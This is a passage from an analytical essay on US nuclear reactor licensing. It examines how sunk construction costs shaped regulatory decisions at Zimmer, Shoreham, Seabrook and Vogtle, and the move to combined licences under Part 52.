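Roberts could reasonably have meant that little can still go wrong when little work remains. He did not say that the Commission should save the plant because it had cost so much. But the small amount of remaining work was a weak reason to let Zimmer continue, because the Commission's main concern was the 98% that the company had already built. If much of that needed redoing, the plant was a good deal further from completion than it looked.

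Bad construction reduces a finished plant's advantage over a plan in the forward-looking comparison. If inspectors discover that the finished plant in the earlier example needs 3 billion dollars of repairs, the threshold for refusing it falls from 6 billion dollars back to 3 billion.

### Refusal by repair bill

The commissioners did not estimate the cost of repairs at Zimmer, and nobody could have done so accurately while thousands of faults were unresolved. Even finding the bad welds would be expensive. TIME described a plan to cut out one weld by each of hundreds of welders and judge the rest of each welder's work by that sample. The magazine suggested that the owners might find it "easier simply to junk the plant".

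By May 1984 the company had stopped work on Zimmer as a nuclear plant, laid off staff and asked to withdraw its licence application, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) noted in a letter to the site manager. The plant became a coal-fired power station. A coal plant can use the same site and power lines, so the owners did not lose everything they had spent.

The Commission never refused Zimmer an operating licence. It set conditions for continuing, and the owners decided not to meet them. For the public the result was much the same as a refusal, since the reactor never ran. But for an agency that fears blame, demanding repairs is easier than refusing a licence. Officials do not have to declare that a plant can never be safe, and if the owner gives up, abandoning the expensive plant looks like the owner's choice.

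It also brings in the cost of making the plant safe, which a regulator concerned only with safety may not weigh. Suppose running the plant would earn its owner 6 billion dollars. The owner will pay for repairs that cost 4 billion but abandon the plant if they cost 7 billion. But the owner's choice is not always best for society. If the repairs cost 5.5 billion and leave an expected harm of 1 billion to the neighbours, the owner gains half a billion by finishing the plant while society loses half a billion. An owner who can charge customers for the repairs whatever happens has even less reason to stop.

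Past spending can still influence officials who rely on repair orders. If they know the full list of repairs would end the project, they may be tempted to shorten the list or call more faults acceptable. The Zimmer order shows no sign of this, since the commissioners demanded a check of the whole plant when it was almost finished. But they had let construction continue for about nineteen months after the company first agreed to reform, perhaps because they were reluctant to stop an expensive project or because they expected the reforms to work.

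Byron and Zimmer make a useful comparison because the same regional office oversaw both. Both plants were expensive and well advanced. At Byron, investigators doubted the inspectors but found no important faults, and the plant got its licence. At Zimmer, investigators found thousands of faults, and the plant never ran as a reactor. We would expect these outcomes if safety evidence decided them, but two cases cannot establish a rule.

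### How often officials refused

A fair test of the regulator would compare every finished reactor that officials refused with every one they licensed. Around 1990 the United States had more than a hundred operating power reactors, so officials had granted at least that many operating licences. Final refusals were much rarer. In March 2013 the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013) carried a news report that the commissioners had upheld the denial of a commercial reactor licence for the first time. The reactor was Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland, which was still unbuilt, and the objection was that the French government owned the company behind it.

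By that account, the commissioners had never upheld a refusal to license a finished commercial reactor. Comparing zero upheld refusals with more than a hundred licensed reactors is rough, because the Commission took over only in 1975 and its predecessor had licensed some of those reactors. The count of refusals also leaves out both plants discussed here, because the licensing board reversed its own refusal to license Byron, and Zimmer's owners withdrew before anyone ruled on their application.

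Late withdrawals are harder to count. TIME counted 100 American nuclear plants cancelled between 1974 and January 1984, but that total does not separate plants that were only planned from plants under construction. The hundredth was Marble Hill, where the builders had repeatedly failed to repair air pockets in the concrete and the expected cost had risen from $1.4 billion to at least $7.7 billion. The owners stopped after spending $2.5 billion, when they still needed to raise more than $5 billion.

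Other projects lingered without a decision from anyone. A public power supplier in Washington State stopped building one of its reactors in 1982 because it was short of money and expected no demand for the electricity before 1986. Opponents thought it should cancel the plant. In May 1984 an appeal board upheld an extension of the construction permit to 1991, even though it assumed for the sake of argument that the supplier could not finish by then. The board wrote that it was "not our mission to superintend utility management". A supplier could cancel a plant like this years later, and the plant would not appear in a list of refusals.

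The lack of final refusals could therefore plausibly mean either that owners repair or abandon faulty plants before the final decision, or that regulators avoid looking for faults. Suppose that in each of two countries a hundred reactors are nearing completion and ten have serious faults. In the first country, inspectors find all ten, the owners repair eight and abandon two, and the regulator licenses 98 sound plants. In the second, two owners run out of money, and a timid regulator licenses the other 98 plants without asking about faults. Both countries end up with 98 licences, two abandoned plants and no refusals.

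To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what officials knew when they granted each licence, and whether they accepted faults in finished plants that they would have rejected earlier. The Byron case supports the kinder explanation, because the regional team found the weak records in 1982 and the company had time to investigate before it got its licence. In July 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reported better ratings for the company in four areas, including quality assurance.

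But the screening was unreliable. At Zimmer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first investigation missed problems that a private detective had noticed. At Byron, the League of Women Voters maintained that serious quality problems would never have reached the hearing without its lawyer, according to a statement in the Commission's hearing record. In 1984 the agency told Congress that it needed more team inspections, more inspectors living near the sites and closer scrutiny of whether new applicants could build a reactor at all, according to the summary in Three Mile Island Alert's *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance*. Since it asked for so many improvements, the agency had probably licensed some plants without looking closely enough, whether or not the money already spent influenced it.

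The record also understates the risk for a company deciding whether to build early. A history of almost no refusals suggests that the chance of refusal is far below the one in six that would deter the developer in the earlier example. But building early also fails when an owner abandons a reactor because the repairs cost too much, as Zimmer's owners did when the plant was 98% complete.

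## Shoreham and Seabrook, one objection with two outcomes

Zimmer's owners gave up on their reactor because the repairs would have cost too much. The NRC was willing to let the owner of Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island, run the plant. But Suffolk County and New York State believed that people could not evacuate the area in time after an accident, and the state eventually made a deal with the owner to close it. Massachusetts raised the same objection to Seabrook, a reactor just across its border in New Hampshire, but Seabrook went into service.

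### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

In April 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant that it expected to cost $65 million to $75 million. The later estimates below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996), except the 1977 figure, which comes from the local broadcaster News 12.

| Year of estimate | Expected cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
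| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | over $1 billion | 1980 |

LILCO finished major construction in 1983 and put the final cost at $5.6 billion. A little of the cost increase came from enlarging the plant, whose planned output the company had raised from 540 to 820 megawatts in 1969. LILCO blamed most of the rest on changing federal safety rules. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) summarises the company's account, in which workers tore out equipment they had already installed and often disturbed other equipment in the process. Delay also added to the cost because LILCO was borrowing to build, and interest made up $2 billion of the final figure.

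State officials put more of the blame on LILCO. A 1984 audit found "gross mismanagement" almost from the start. In December 1985 the New York Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, attributed $1.4 billion of the cost to the managers' mistakes.

### The county refuses to plan

When LILCO received its construction permit in 1973, federal officials paid little attention to evacuation because they expected safety equipment to make it unnecessary. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania changed their minds in 1979. The next year, Congress and the NRC made an adequate emergency plan a condition of every new operating licence. Bagdasarian (1990) explains in *Emergency Offsite Planning and Nuclear Power Plants* that such a plan covers everyone within about ten miles of the reactor and settles who will warn them, who will direct the traffic and how often the emergency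 workers will practise. Police and local officials do much of this work, so the requirement gave local governments influence over plants that companies had been building for years.

Suffolk County used that influence on 17 February 1983, when its legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, according to *Nuclear Waste* (Bolger and Twarowski, 2009). Governor Mario Cuomo then ordered state officials not to approve any LILCO-sponsored plan. Opponents pointed out that Long Island is a dead end and that its roads are crowded even on an ordinary day.

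LILCO wrote its own emergency plan, in which its employees would do the work of the missing officials, and tested it in 1986 without the state or county. *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave no overall verdict on the plan because opponents were disputing LILCO's legal authority to carry it out.

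A pro-nuclear group also sued the county, joined by LILCO and the local school district, which at one point got about $32 million of its $40 million budget from the plant. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in March 1987. The judges wrote in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987) that Suffolk had not stopped LILCO from seeking a licence and "simply has refused to cooperate". The county could therefore lawfully stay out of the planning, but only the NRC could refuse the licence.

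### Testing before the decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let LILCO start the reactor before settling the evacuation dispute. Its *Issuance of Facility Operating License NPF-36* (1985), dated 3 July, allowed LILCO to run the plant at up to 5% of full power. On the same day a federal appeals court refused to block the licence, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985) records. LILCO began low-power tests that August. Its managers thought they would probably get a full licence and that waiting would only add to the cost.

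Even a short test at low power makes the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, and someone has to clean them up afterwards. At Shoreham, this first step made refusal more expensive, although raising the power in steps had looked like a safeguard in the Fermi case. Suppose that cleaning up the plant in the earlier example costs half a billion dollars. Refusing before the test would save society that money. After the test, society has to pay it whether the plant runs or not, so the threshold for refusing rises by half a billion. A forward-looking comparison is right to include this increase, but an owner can cause it by testing early. Dismantling Shoreham and disposing of its fuel eventually cost about $300 million. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later ran the state authority that closed the plant, called the low-power licence one of the federal government's great mistakes.

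On 26 August 1985 a licensing board refused Shoreham a full licence because Suffolk County's refusal to cooperate made LILCO's emergency plan inadequate. On 24 July 1986 the commissioners reversed the decision and sent the case back, telling the board to assume that in a real accident the county would act responsibly and use LILCO's plan as the best one available. Lawyers called this the "realism doctrine". The Shoreham board was given a new assumption about how officials would behave, whereas the Byron board had the results of some 200,000 rechecks to consider when it changed its mind.

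### A new rule for two plants

By early 1987 Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts had also refused to submit evacuation plans, in his case for the Massachusetts part of Seabrook's emergency zone. That March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed writing the realism doctrine into its rules. The public sent it about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters, and petitions with some 16,300 names. The commission adopted the rule on 29 October 1987.

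A company could now get a licence with an emergency plan of its own if it met three conditions. It had to show that it fell short of the usual standards wholly or largely because state or local governments would not take part. It had to have made a sustained, good-faith effort to win their cooperation. And its plan had to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. When judging the plan, a licensing board could presume that officials would generally follow it in an emergency. Opponents could rebut the presumption, for example by producing an adequate plan of their own that they would really use. But if Suffolk had produced an adequate plan, it would have removed its own objection to the licence.

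The money already spent on the two plants probably influenced the rule. The NRC acknowledged that, among plants with pending applications, the rule would affect only Shoreham and Seabrook. In explaining the rule, the NRC wrote that Congress had not meant a lack of local participation to prevent the licensing of "substantially completed" plants. A spokesman quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Dukakis to Fight Nuclear Rule* said that the proposal was partly a response to the two governors.

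In a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in February 1987, lawyers for the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the agency's staff of being more willing to abandon a safety rule than to refuse an operating licence. They pointed out that companies had built these plants "at their own risk", and cited the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling on the Fermi reactor. For thirty years the agency had promised to ignore a utility's costs when it decided on an operating licence.

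The NRC denied any economic motive. It said it was carrying out a policy Congress had adopted in 1980, when legislators had not wanted to "penalize" a company because a state or county had no acceptable plan. It conceded that "penalize" could refer to the company's costs, but thought it might equally refer to the unfairness of letting outsiders block a plant. The House had also just voted, 261 to 160, against an amendment that would have stopped the NRC from applying the rule to two specific plants.

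The final rule was also stricter than the staff draft the lawyers had objected to, which, as they read it, required only "reasonable" and "feasible" efforts from the company. The commissioners kept the adequate protection requirement and rejected an option that would have let them license a plant on the company's best efforts alone. An agency that cared only about rescuing the two plants would probably have chosen that option.

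Massachusetts, New York and others challenged the rule in court and lost. In the First Circuit's *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts, Petitioner, v. United States of America* (1988), the judges found it reasonable to predict that officials would follow the only existing plan in an emergency. They saw nothing in the text that allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider costs, and noted that the agency had disclaimed that motive. But they were deciding whether the rule was reasonable, not why the NRC wanted it, and outsiders had little evidence about its reasons. Two days before the rule was adopted, NRC chairman Lando Zech told a congressman that it would be "wholly inappropriate" to provide a record of the agency's contacts with utilities about the rule.

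If neither plant had been built, the NRC would have had much less reason to hurry, because a company that meets county opposition before construction can choose another site. The investment therefore very likely explains why the NRC took up the question in 1987. That does not mean the agency accepted more danger than it would have for an unbuilt plant. The realism doctrine is a claim about how officials behave in an emergency, and its truth does not depend on how much a company has spent.

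One weakness of the doctrine is that officials who want to help may still do badly if they have never practised, and under the new rule, governments that refused to take part did not have to join the required exercises. Lawyers for the Union of Concerned Scientists thought this would bring back the improvised response that had proved chaotic at Three Mile Island. The NRC replied that it had never treated emergency planning quite like safety equipment, pointing out that a plant could run with deficient plans for four months before the agency had to decide whether to shut it down. The lawyers answered that such a grace period was normal when a new rule applied to old plants.

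Some of the argument did not depend on past spending. *Federal Power Over Nuclear Power* (1987), a New York Times editorial, warned that nobody would build new plants if local authorities could veto them. Other people openly wanted the investment to count, or feared that it would. One supporter of the rule wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that leaving finished plants idle was an economic waste, while a group of opponents told the agency that its job was to protect public health rather than the utilities' investment. The supporter had a fair point under a cost-benefit test, but the NRC had to decide on safety alone.

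LILCO had a real grievance, because the federal government had approved the site before it required anyone to show that people could evacuate the area. Senator Humphrey had predicted in 1954 that companies in this position would press for a licence, and "justifiably so". The owners of the Fermi reactor had known which safety questions were open when they started building, but in 1973 LILCO had no reason to expect that a county could hold up its licence by refusing to plan for an evacuation.

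### The state closes a plant that the NRC licenses

In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl explosion, New York's legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which could close Shoreham without the state having to persuade the NRC. LIPA could also take over LILCO, by force if necessary. LILCO had lost public support in September 1985, when Hurricane Gloria left some customers without electricity for up to two weeks. Kessel thought the storm turned Cuomo into an active opponent of the plant.

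LIPA offered LILCO's shareholders $8.75 a share in March 1988, $10 in April and $12 in May, and the company's directors rejected each offer. According to TIME, the state was preparing a $7.8 billion takeover bid, and Cuomo gave LILCO until midnight on 25 May to avoid it by selling the Shoreham plant. The two sides announced a deal about an hour and a half after the deadline, early on 26 May.

LILCO agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar and to pay for dismantling it. In return, the state promised rate increases of 5% a year for at least three years. "We have gotten everything we wanted," Cuomo said, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Critics thought customers would pay too much. The Public Service Commission still had to approve the deal, and the legislature had to approve part of it.

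In September 1988, while the politicians argued, a licensing board approved LILCO's application for a full-power licence, accepting the company's argument that "realism" meant state and local officials would cooperate in an accident (Los Angeles Times, *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*).

Cuomo and LILCO signed a second agreement on 28 February 1989. It kept the one-dollar price, and LILCO promised never to run the plant even if it received a licence. But on 17 April the company's chairman and its president went to the NRC to discuss the plant's readiness for full power, according to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989). They may have wanted the licence in case the agreement fell through, since LILCO's shareholders had not yet approved it.

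The NRC issued the full-power licence on 21 April 1989, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Power Station License Transfer* (Taylor, 1992), a paper by the agency's staff. *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012) gives 20 April, which may be the date of the commissioners' vote. LILCO's shareholders approved the agreement on 28 June, and the company then prepared to remove the fuel.

The federal regulator therefore granted the licence, and the state stopped the plant. Accounts of Shoreham often confuse their roles, partly because the first settlement came eleven months before the licence. In May 1988 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the NRC had refused to license the plant, although the commissioners had reversed the board's refusal almost two years earlier. Kessel later said that Shoreham would have gone into commercial operation if the state had not made its deal.

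The April 1989 licence is poor evidence that the investment influenced the NRC, because LILCO had already promised not to run the plant. The commissioners' 1986 reversal and the 1987 rule are better evidence, because LILCO still meant to run the plant at that time.

Federal officials were reluctant to see Shoreham dismantled. The Los Angeles Times' *Cuomo Fails to Win Bush Approval to Dismantle Nuclear Power Plant* describes a White House meeting at which the governor failed to convince President George Bush that the state should dismantle the plant rather than mothball it. The NRC still transferred the licence to LIPA in February 1992 and approved LIPA's dismantling plan that June. LIPA finished the work in 1994, and the NRC ended the licence in May 1995.

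### Who paid for Shoreham

LILCO's customers bore most of the cost. The Public Service Commission would not let the company charge them for the $1.4 billion that the commission blamed on management, which left $4.2 billion for them to repay over 40 years. According to the New York State Comptroller, they also covered $965 million in decommissioning, closure and property costs, so their share came to almost $5.2 billion before interest. Rate increases between February 1989 and December 1993 compounded to about 31%. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, 32% of its electricity bill, and the average business paid $3,735.

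Suffolk had sued LILCO for racketeering, claiming that it had lied to the Public Service Commission to win rate increases. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989) reported a proposed settlement that would give customers a little back by cutting rates by $400 million.

LILCO's shareholders absorbed the disallowed $1.4 billion. They also went without dividends for five years, a loss the company valued at about $1 billion. These sums partly overlap, because LILCO kept the unpaid dividends and could use them to cover its losses. Kessel put the shareholders' total at close to $2 billion and thought it should have been higher.

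Taxpayers paid less, and their share was less visible. LILCO could deduct more than $780 million of the disallowed costs from its taxable income, although it pointed out that depreciation would have given it a similar deduction if the plant had run. The state had also advanced $15.3 million to LIPA, which could not repay it in 1995. The school district near the plant had to manage without most of its tax base once the temporary payments that replaced Shoreham's taxes ran down.

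In 1997 LIPA, a public authority, agreed to take over LILCO's electricity network and most of the costs LILCO was still recovering from customers, including Shoreham's, according to CNNfn's *Lilco agreement reached* (1997). Customers kept paying those costs through their bills after the takeover. In 2009 about half of LIPA's $7 billion debt still came from Shoreham.

Only part of this was a cost of closing the plant. Customers would have had to pay for construction even if Shoreham had run, and when the legislature created LIPA, it expected rates to keep rising in that case. The forward-looking cost of closing Shoreham was the value of the electricity it would have produced, minus the cost of running it, plus the cost of dismantling it early. The $965 million overstates the cost of early dismantling, because $418 million of it went to local governments as taxes and similar payments, which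 moved money from customers to other people on Long Island. The state could weigh the forward-looking cost of closing the plant against the expected harm from accidents.

Nobody seems to have agreed on what Shoreham's electricity was worth. Under the 1988 deal, new power stations were to replace its supply, but a few years later both LILCO and the State Energy Office thought Long Island would need no extra capacity before 2005. If they were right, Shoreham would mostly have replaced power from existing plants, and its output would have been worth little more than the fuel and running costs saved at those plants. So it is hard to say whether the state's decision was good, even though the total bill was very large.

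### Why LILCO kept spending and why it stopped

Shoreham became a well-known case in research on escalation of commitment. Most of that research had studied individuals, but *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examined an organisation, LILCO, over the 23 years in which the plant's cost rose from an estimated $75 million to more than $5 billion. The case supported a temporal model of escalation, in which the forces that keep a failing project going change as it gets older. Ross and Staw also used the case to develop a theory of how such projects end, since LILCO abandoned the plant through a negotiated agreement with the state.

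The early decisions need no psychological explanation, because in the mid-1960s demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year and the federal government was urging companies to build reactors. Poor forecasts can explain some of the later spending, since even a company that ignores sunk costs will carry on if it always believes that the plant is nearly finished. In 1973 LILCO expected to finish the plant in four years for $560 million, but it took ten years and spent ten times as much.

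LILCO also had a financial reason to continue. It could not charge customers for the interest on its construction loans during construction, and it could not count on recovering the cost of a plant that never ran. Patrick Halpin, a former Suffolk County executive, told News 12 that LILCO wanted to get the plant running so that it could "begin recouping the cost". The construction money was sunk for society, but LILCO could still hope to recover billions of dollars of it from its customers by opening the plant. The rules for setting electricity rates may therefore explain its persistence in the 1980s better than the sunk-cost effect does.

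The settlement also helps to explain why LILCO stopped. It let the company recover most of its costs without running the reactor, so LILCO no longer had to choose between opening Shoreham and going bankrupt. Matthew Cordaro, a former LILCO vice president, called it a "sweetheart deal" and said accepting it was an easy decision for the company, though not such a good one for its customers. LILCO also told the Comptroller that Shoreham had led to a shake-up of its management. This may have made stopping easier, because new managers have fewer past decisions to defend.

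The state's solution could encourage other utilities to build without knowing whether they will get a licence. As in the earlier example, a developer has more reason to take that risk if it can charge its customers for a failed plant. New York protected LILCO only after Shoreham was built, too late to affect the decision to build it. But other utilities could see that a state might rescue a company from an unusable plant, and that customers would pay most of the bill. Irving Like, a lawyer who had fought Shoreham for years, expected utilities to become more careful instead. He may have been right, since LILCO's shareholders still lost well over a billion dollars.

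### Why Seabrook ran

Seabrook's lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, before regulators had licensed the plant. The bankruptcy did not make the reactor less useful, and the creditors were more likely to get their money back if it ran. The owners continued with the licence application.

The NRC revised its rules a second time after the finished plant at Seabrook ran into one of them. An appeal board had considered whether the plant needed a system for quickly warning the public before it could run low-power tests. Stello (1988) explains in *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements* that the dispute led the agency to propose changes to the emergency planning required for such tests. But a regulator has to clarify its rules when a case shows that they are unclear, and the cases that reach this stage will involve plants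 that are already built.

A licensing board later authorised full power at Seabrook, and the NRC let the decision take effect immediately. The plant received its licence in March 1990. Massachusetts took the case to the D.C. Circuit, which unanimously upheld the NRC on 25 January 1991 (Cordes 1991, *Litigation Report 1991-02*).

The NRC licensed both plants over the same objection, so its view of evacuation cannot explain why only one of them ran. The outcomes differed because New York could do more after licensing than Massachusetts could. New York set LILCO's rates and had created an authority that could buy or seize the company. Massachusetts had no such power over a New Hampshire utility. Its refusal to help with emergency planning also covered only part of Seabrook's emergency zone, and New Hampshire law required the state's emergency agency to help. At Shoreham, both the county and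 the state had refused.

New York also had an easier way to pay for closing its plant. LILCO owned all of Shoreham, so the state could settle with one company. It could then recover the cost from people on Long Island, where almost two-thirds of respondents to a 1984 *Newsday* poll had said the plant should not operate. To close Seabrook the same way, Massachusetts would have had to compensate several owners for a plant in another state, and it could not have added the cost to their New Hampshire customers' bills.

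## The American reform that moved the decision before construction

On 18 April 1989, three days before it licensed Shoreham, the NRC published Part 52, a rule intended to settle such disputes before construction. It created the combined licence, under which opponents would argue about the design, the site and most of the emergency planning at that stage. After construction, the NRC would mainly check that the company had built what its licence described.

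### Who wanted an earlier decision

Under two-step licensing, companies could start building with an incomplete design and finish it during construction. The D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) describes how this "design-as-you-go" approach led the NRC to "regulate-as-you-go", adding requirements as the plans changed. Almost every American reactor was one of a kind, so inspectors struggled to verify each plant or to apply lessons from one plant to another. The NRC tried several times to get a new law from Congress. In 1987 it decided to change the system under its existing powers by encouraging standard designs and settling as many questions as possible before construction.

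The industry mainly feared a late refusal. When the NRC published a draft that still allowed some arguments after construction, a utility group called NUMARC replied that "no one could seriously consider ordering a new plant" on those terms, according to the NRC's account in the Federal Register. Investors had reason to fear this too, because a finished plant without a licence earns nothing to repay them. State governors also wanted some decisions made earlier, and in 1987 their national association recommended that the NRC approve emergency plans before allowing construction.

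The idea of a single licence dates back to the Atomic Energy Act. In May 1954 a representative of Detroit Edison asked Congress for one licence that would set out in advance every condition a company had to meet. Twelve days later the committee added a clause that let the government combine licences, and in 1989 the NRC relied on that clause.

### From a certified design to a finished plant

The process can begin when a reactor manufacturer asks the NRC to certify a design before anyone has chosen a site. The NRC invites public comments and may hold a hearing. For a conventional reactor, the design must cover everything that affects safe operation, except site-specific features such as the water intake. It must also be detailed enough for engineers to write specifications for buying and installing the equipment. Under the 1989 rule, a certification lasted 15 years, and any number of plants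 could use it.

A power company can separately obtain an early site permit, which lasts up to 20 years. The permit sets limits that a future plant must respect, but it does not authorise the company to build a reactor. To start preparing the ground, the company must have a plan for restoring the site in case it never builds the plant.

The company then applies for a combined licence, and the NRC holds the main hearing. If the company has chosen a certified design and an approved site, the only question about them at the hearing is whether the design fits the site. The company can instead propose an uncertified design or a new site, but then it has to defend that design or site at this hearing.

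The licence includes acceptance criteria, which are the results the finished plant must achieve in specified inspections, tests and analyses. One criterion might require a pump to deliver a certain flow of water. Opponents can challenge the criteria at the main hearing, before the company has built anything that must meet them.

During construction, NRC staff inspect the work and publish notices of what they have approved. A company that wants to depart from its licence needs an amendment, which can lead to another hearing. When the plant is finished, the NRC must find that it meets the acceptance criteria. Under the 1989 rule, opponents had 60 days to request a hearing and had to present evidence that the plant failed a particular criterion. The Department of Energy wanted no hearing at this stage. The NRC kept the hearing because it had never been through the process and doubted that officials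 could check every criterion without using judgement.

Fixing the criteria early makes it harder for past spending to influence the final decision. An official can stretch a word like "adequate" much more easily than declare that a pump passed a test it failed. The main safety decision also comes when little money is at stake, so the threshold for refusal is still low.

### The objection about late evidence

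Several public interest groups accused the NRC of shutting the public out. The Union of Concerned Scientists called a licensing process without uncertainty a sham, and an Ohio group thought each side would have a 50% chance of winning in a perfectly fair process. The NRC replied that it was moving the uncertainty to the beginning, not removing it. It also pointed out that if opponents could argue every design question twice, with an even chance each time, they would have a 75% chance of blocking the plant.

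Another group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, argued that two-step licensing had fixed many problems in existing reactors. The NRC answered that those problems had been found because companies had to settle the design and make the plant match it before operation, and that Part 52 required the same. This is a good answer where a fault violates a specific criterion. But the local groups at Byron won another hearing without pointing to any such fault, and under Part 52 they might well not have got one.

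The critics' best argument concerned safety evidence that emerges during construction. The NRC's 1988 draft would have allowed a late hearing if significant new information showed that the design or site needed changes to protect the public. The final rule instead let anyone petition the NRC to change the licence, and left the NRC to decide whether to act and whether to hold a hearing.

Eric Glitzenstein, a lawyer for the critics, gave a Senate committee an example. Suppose the NRC certifies a design in 1991, and a company gets a licence in 2002 to build it near Reno, Nevada. In 2006, with the plant half built, scientists discover a serious safety problem in the design. The people of Reno had no reason to attend the 1991 proceedings, and they cannot demand a hearing now because the plant matches its licence.

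The critics challenged the rule in court, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act required two steps. Some who had commented on the draft cited the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling on the Fermi reactor. The NRC replied that the ruling allowed it to postpone the final safety finding but did not require it to. In November 1990 three judges of the D.C. Circuit accepted the combined licence but struck down the limits on late hearings, as ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1990) records.

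The full court reversed that part of the decision in 1992, by six votes to four. Judge David Sentelle, who had sat on the earlier panel, wrote for the majority that the act required hearings but did not say the NRC must hear every issue at each one. The Supreme Court had let other agencies rely on their earlier general decisions. Anyone with new evidence could file a petition and go to court if the NRC unreasonably rejected it.

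Judge Patricia Wald answered in dissent that nobody can raise an issue at a hearing held before the evidence exists. Her examples were accidents at other plants, earthquakes, and communities that stop cooperating with evacuation plans. She added that if the NRC refused a hearing, a court reviewing the refusal would have no hearing record to examine.

Her objection is particularly serious if past spending can sway officials. Suppose the NRC licenses a plant because it expects half a billion dollars of harm, and a study published just before completion raises the estimate to 7 billion. Even a regulator using a cost-benefit test should now refuse to let the plant run, but the plant's opponents have to persuade the agency that approved the design. They have fewer rights at the stage when the agency has the most to lose by agreeing with them. But if every new study guaranteed a hearing, companies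 would face much the same risk of late refusal as before. The 1988 draft was a reasonable compromise because it required opponents to show that the new information was significant.

Wald also thought that such a large change should come from Congress, and both houses had by then approved legislation to make it. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 became law that October and confirmed the combined licence, so the NRC no longer had to rely on its reading of the 1954 act.

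### Vogtle passes its checks

No company completed a reactor under the new process until the 2020s. Georgia Power and its partners added two reactors to the Vogtle plant in Georgia, using a Westinghouse design called the AP1000. The NRC had certified the design in 2006 and approved an amended version in 2011. Work at the site began in 2009, and the NRC issued the combined licences on 10 February 2012, according to the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*.

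Plant Vogtle's two new reactors were originally planned to cost $14 billion and start commercial operation in 2016 and 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Unit 3 started in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. The owners' costs reached about $31 billion, according to WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. Counting the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid the owners to get out of the construction contract, the total was nearly $35 billion.

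By 29 July 2022 the builders of Unit 3 had finished all 398 required inspections, tests and analyses (AllOnGeorgia). On 3 August the NRC issued its *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022). Georgia Power needed no other finding before loading the fuel. Officials had been inspecting the work and reviewing the company's reports during construction, so the five-day gap does not suggest that they rushed. Unit 4 received its authorisation on 28 July 2023 (NRC, 2023).

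The final step therefore worked as intended. The NRC did not have to decide, with tens of billions of dollars at stake, whether the design was safe. But Unit 3 met its criteria, so nobody found out how firmly officials would have treated a failure. They would probably have told the company to fix the fault and test again, as at Byron, rather than abandon the plant.

The harder decisions came during construction. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Westinghouse and Southern Nuclear, the licence holder, found they needed to change the design, and many of the changes departed from the certified version. These changes needed NRC approval through licence amendments. Each decision came after the owners had spent more money, and a refusal could have delayed the builders or forced them to redo work. Refusing one amendment is easier than refusing a whole plant, as with the stepwise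 power increases at Fermi. But the more a company changes its design after receiving a licence, the more safety decisions officials must make under the pressure that an early licence was supposed to avoid.

### V.C. Summer and the limits of early permission

Two more AP1000 reactors were under construction at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, where the owners had held combined licences since 2012. In 2017 the owners, not the NRC, halted construction after spending about $9 billion. Costs had risen, the schedule had slipped, and Westinghouse, which was building the reactors at both plants, had gone bankrupt that March.

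An early licence protects a company from building a plant and then being refused permission to run it, but not from other losses. If the remaining work will cost more than the finished plant would earn, the owner should stop, even if it has a licence. Vogtle and V.C. Summer had the same design, builder and kind of licence, so the licence cannot explain why only Vogtle was finished. The owners of each project had to judge whether the remaining work was worth its cost.

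Early permission is more useful to a company that has not started building. The NRC issued combined licences for Fermi 3 in 2015, for two reactors at the William States Lee site in 2016 and for North Anna 3 in 2017. Fermi 3 would stand on the site of the old breeder reactor. None of the four was under construction in spring 2024, when the EIA reported that nobody was building a power reactor in the United States. Their owners had paid for applications and reviews but could wait or give up without abandoning a half-built plant.

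### Why new designs use two steps again

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2007) described the procedures in Part 52 as additions to two-step licensing, and several recent projects have gone back to construction permits. The NRC has issued permits for Hermes 1 and Hermes 2, two projects in Tennessee with reactors cooled by molten salt. In early 2026 it was reviewing another application, for Project Long Mott in Texas, which plans to use reactors cooled by helium. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River application is for a small water-cooled reactor of a type that no American company has yet operated.

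The most likely reason is that these designs are not finished. A construction permit allows the developer to start building while engineers complete the details, whereas a combined licence would require it to complete much more of the design first and then seek amendments if construction revealed problems. The developer accepts some risk of a late refusal in return for an earlier start and more freedom to change its plans.

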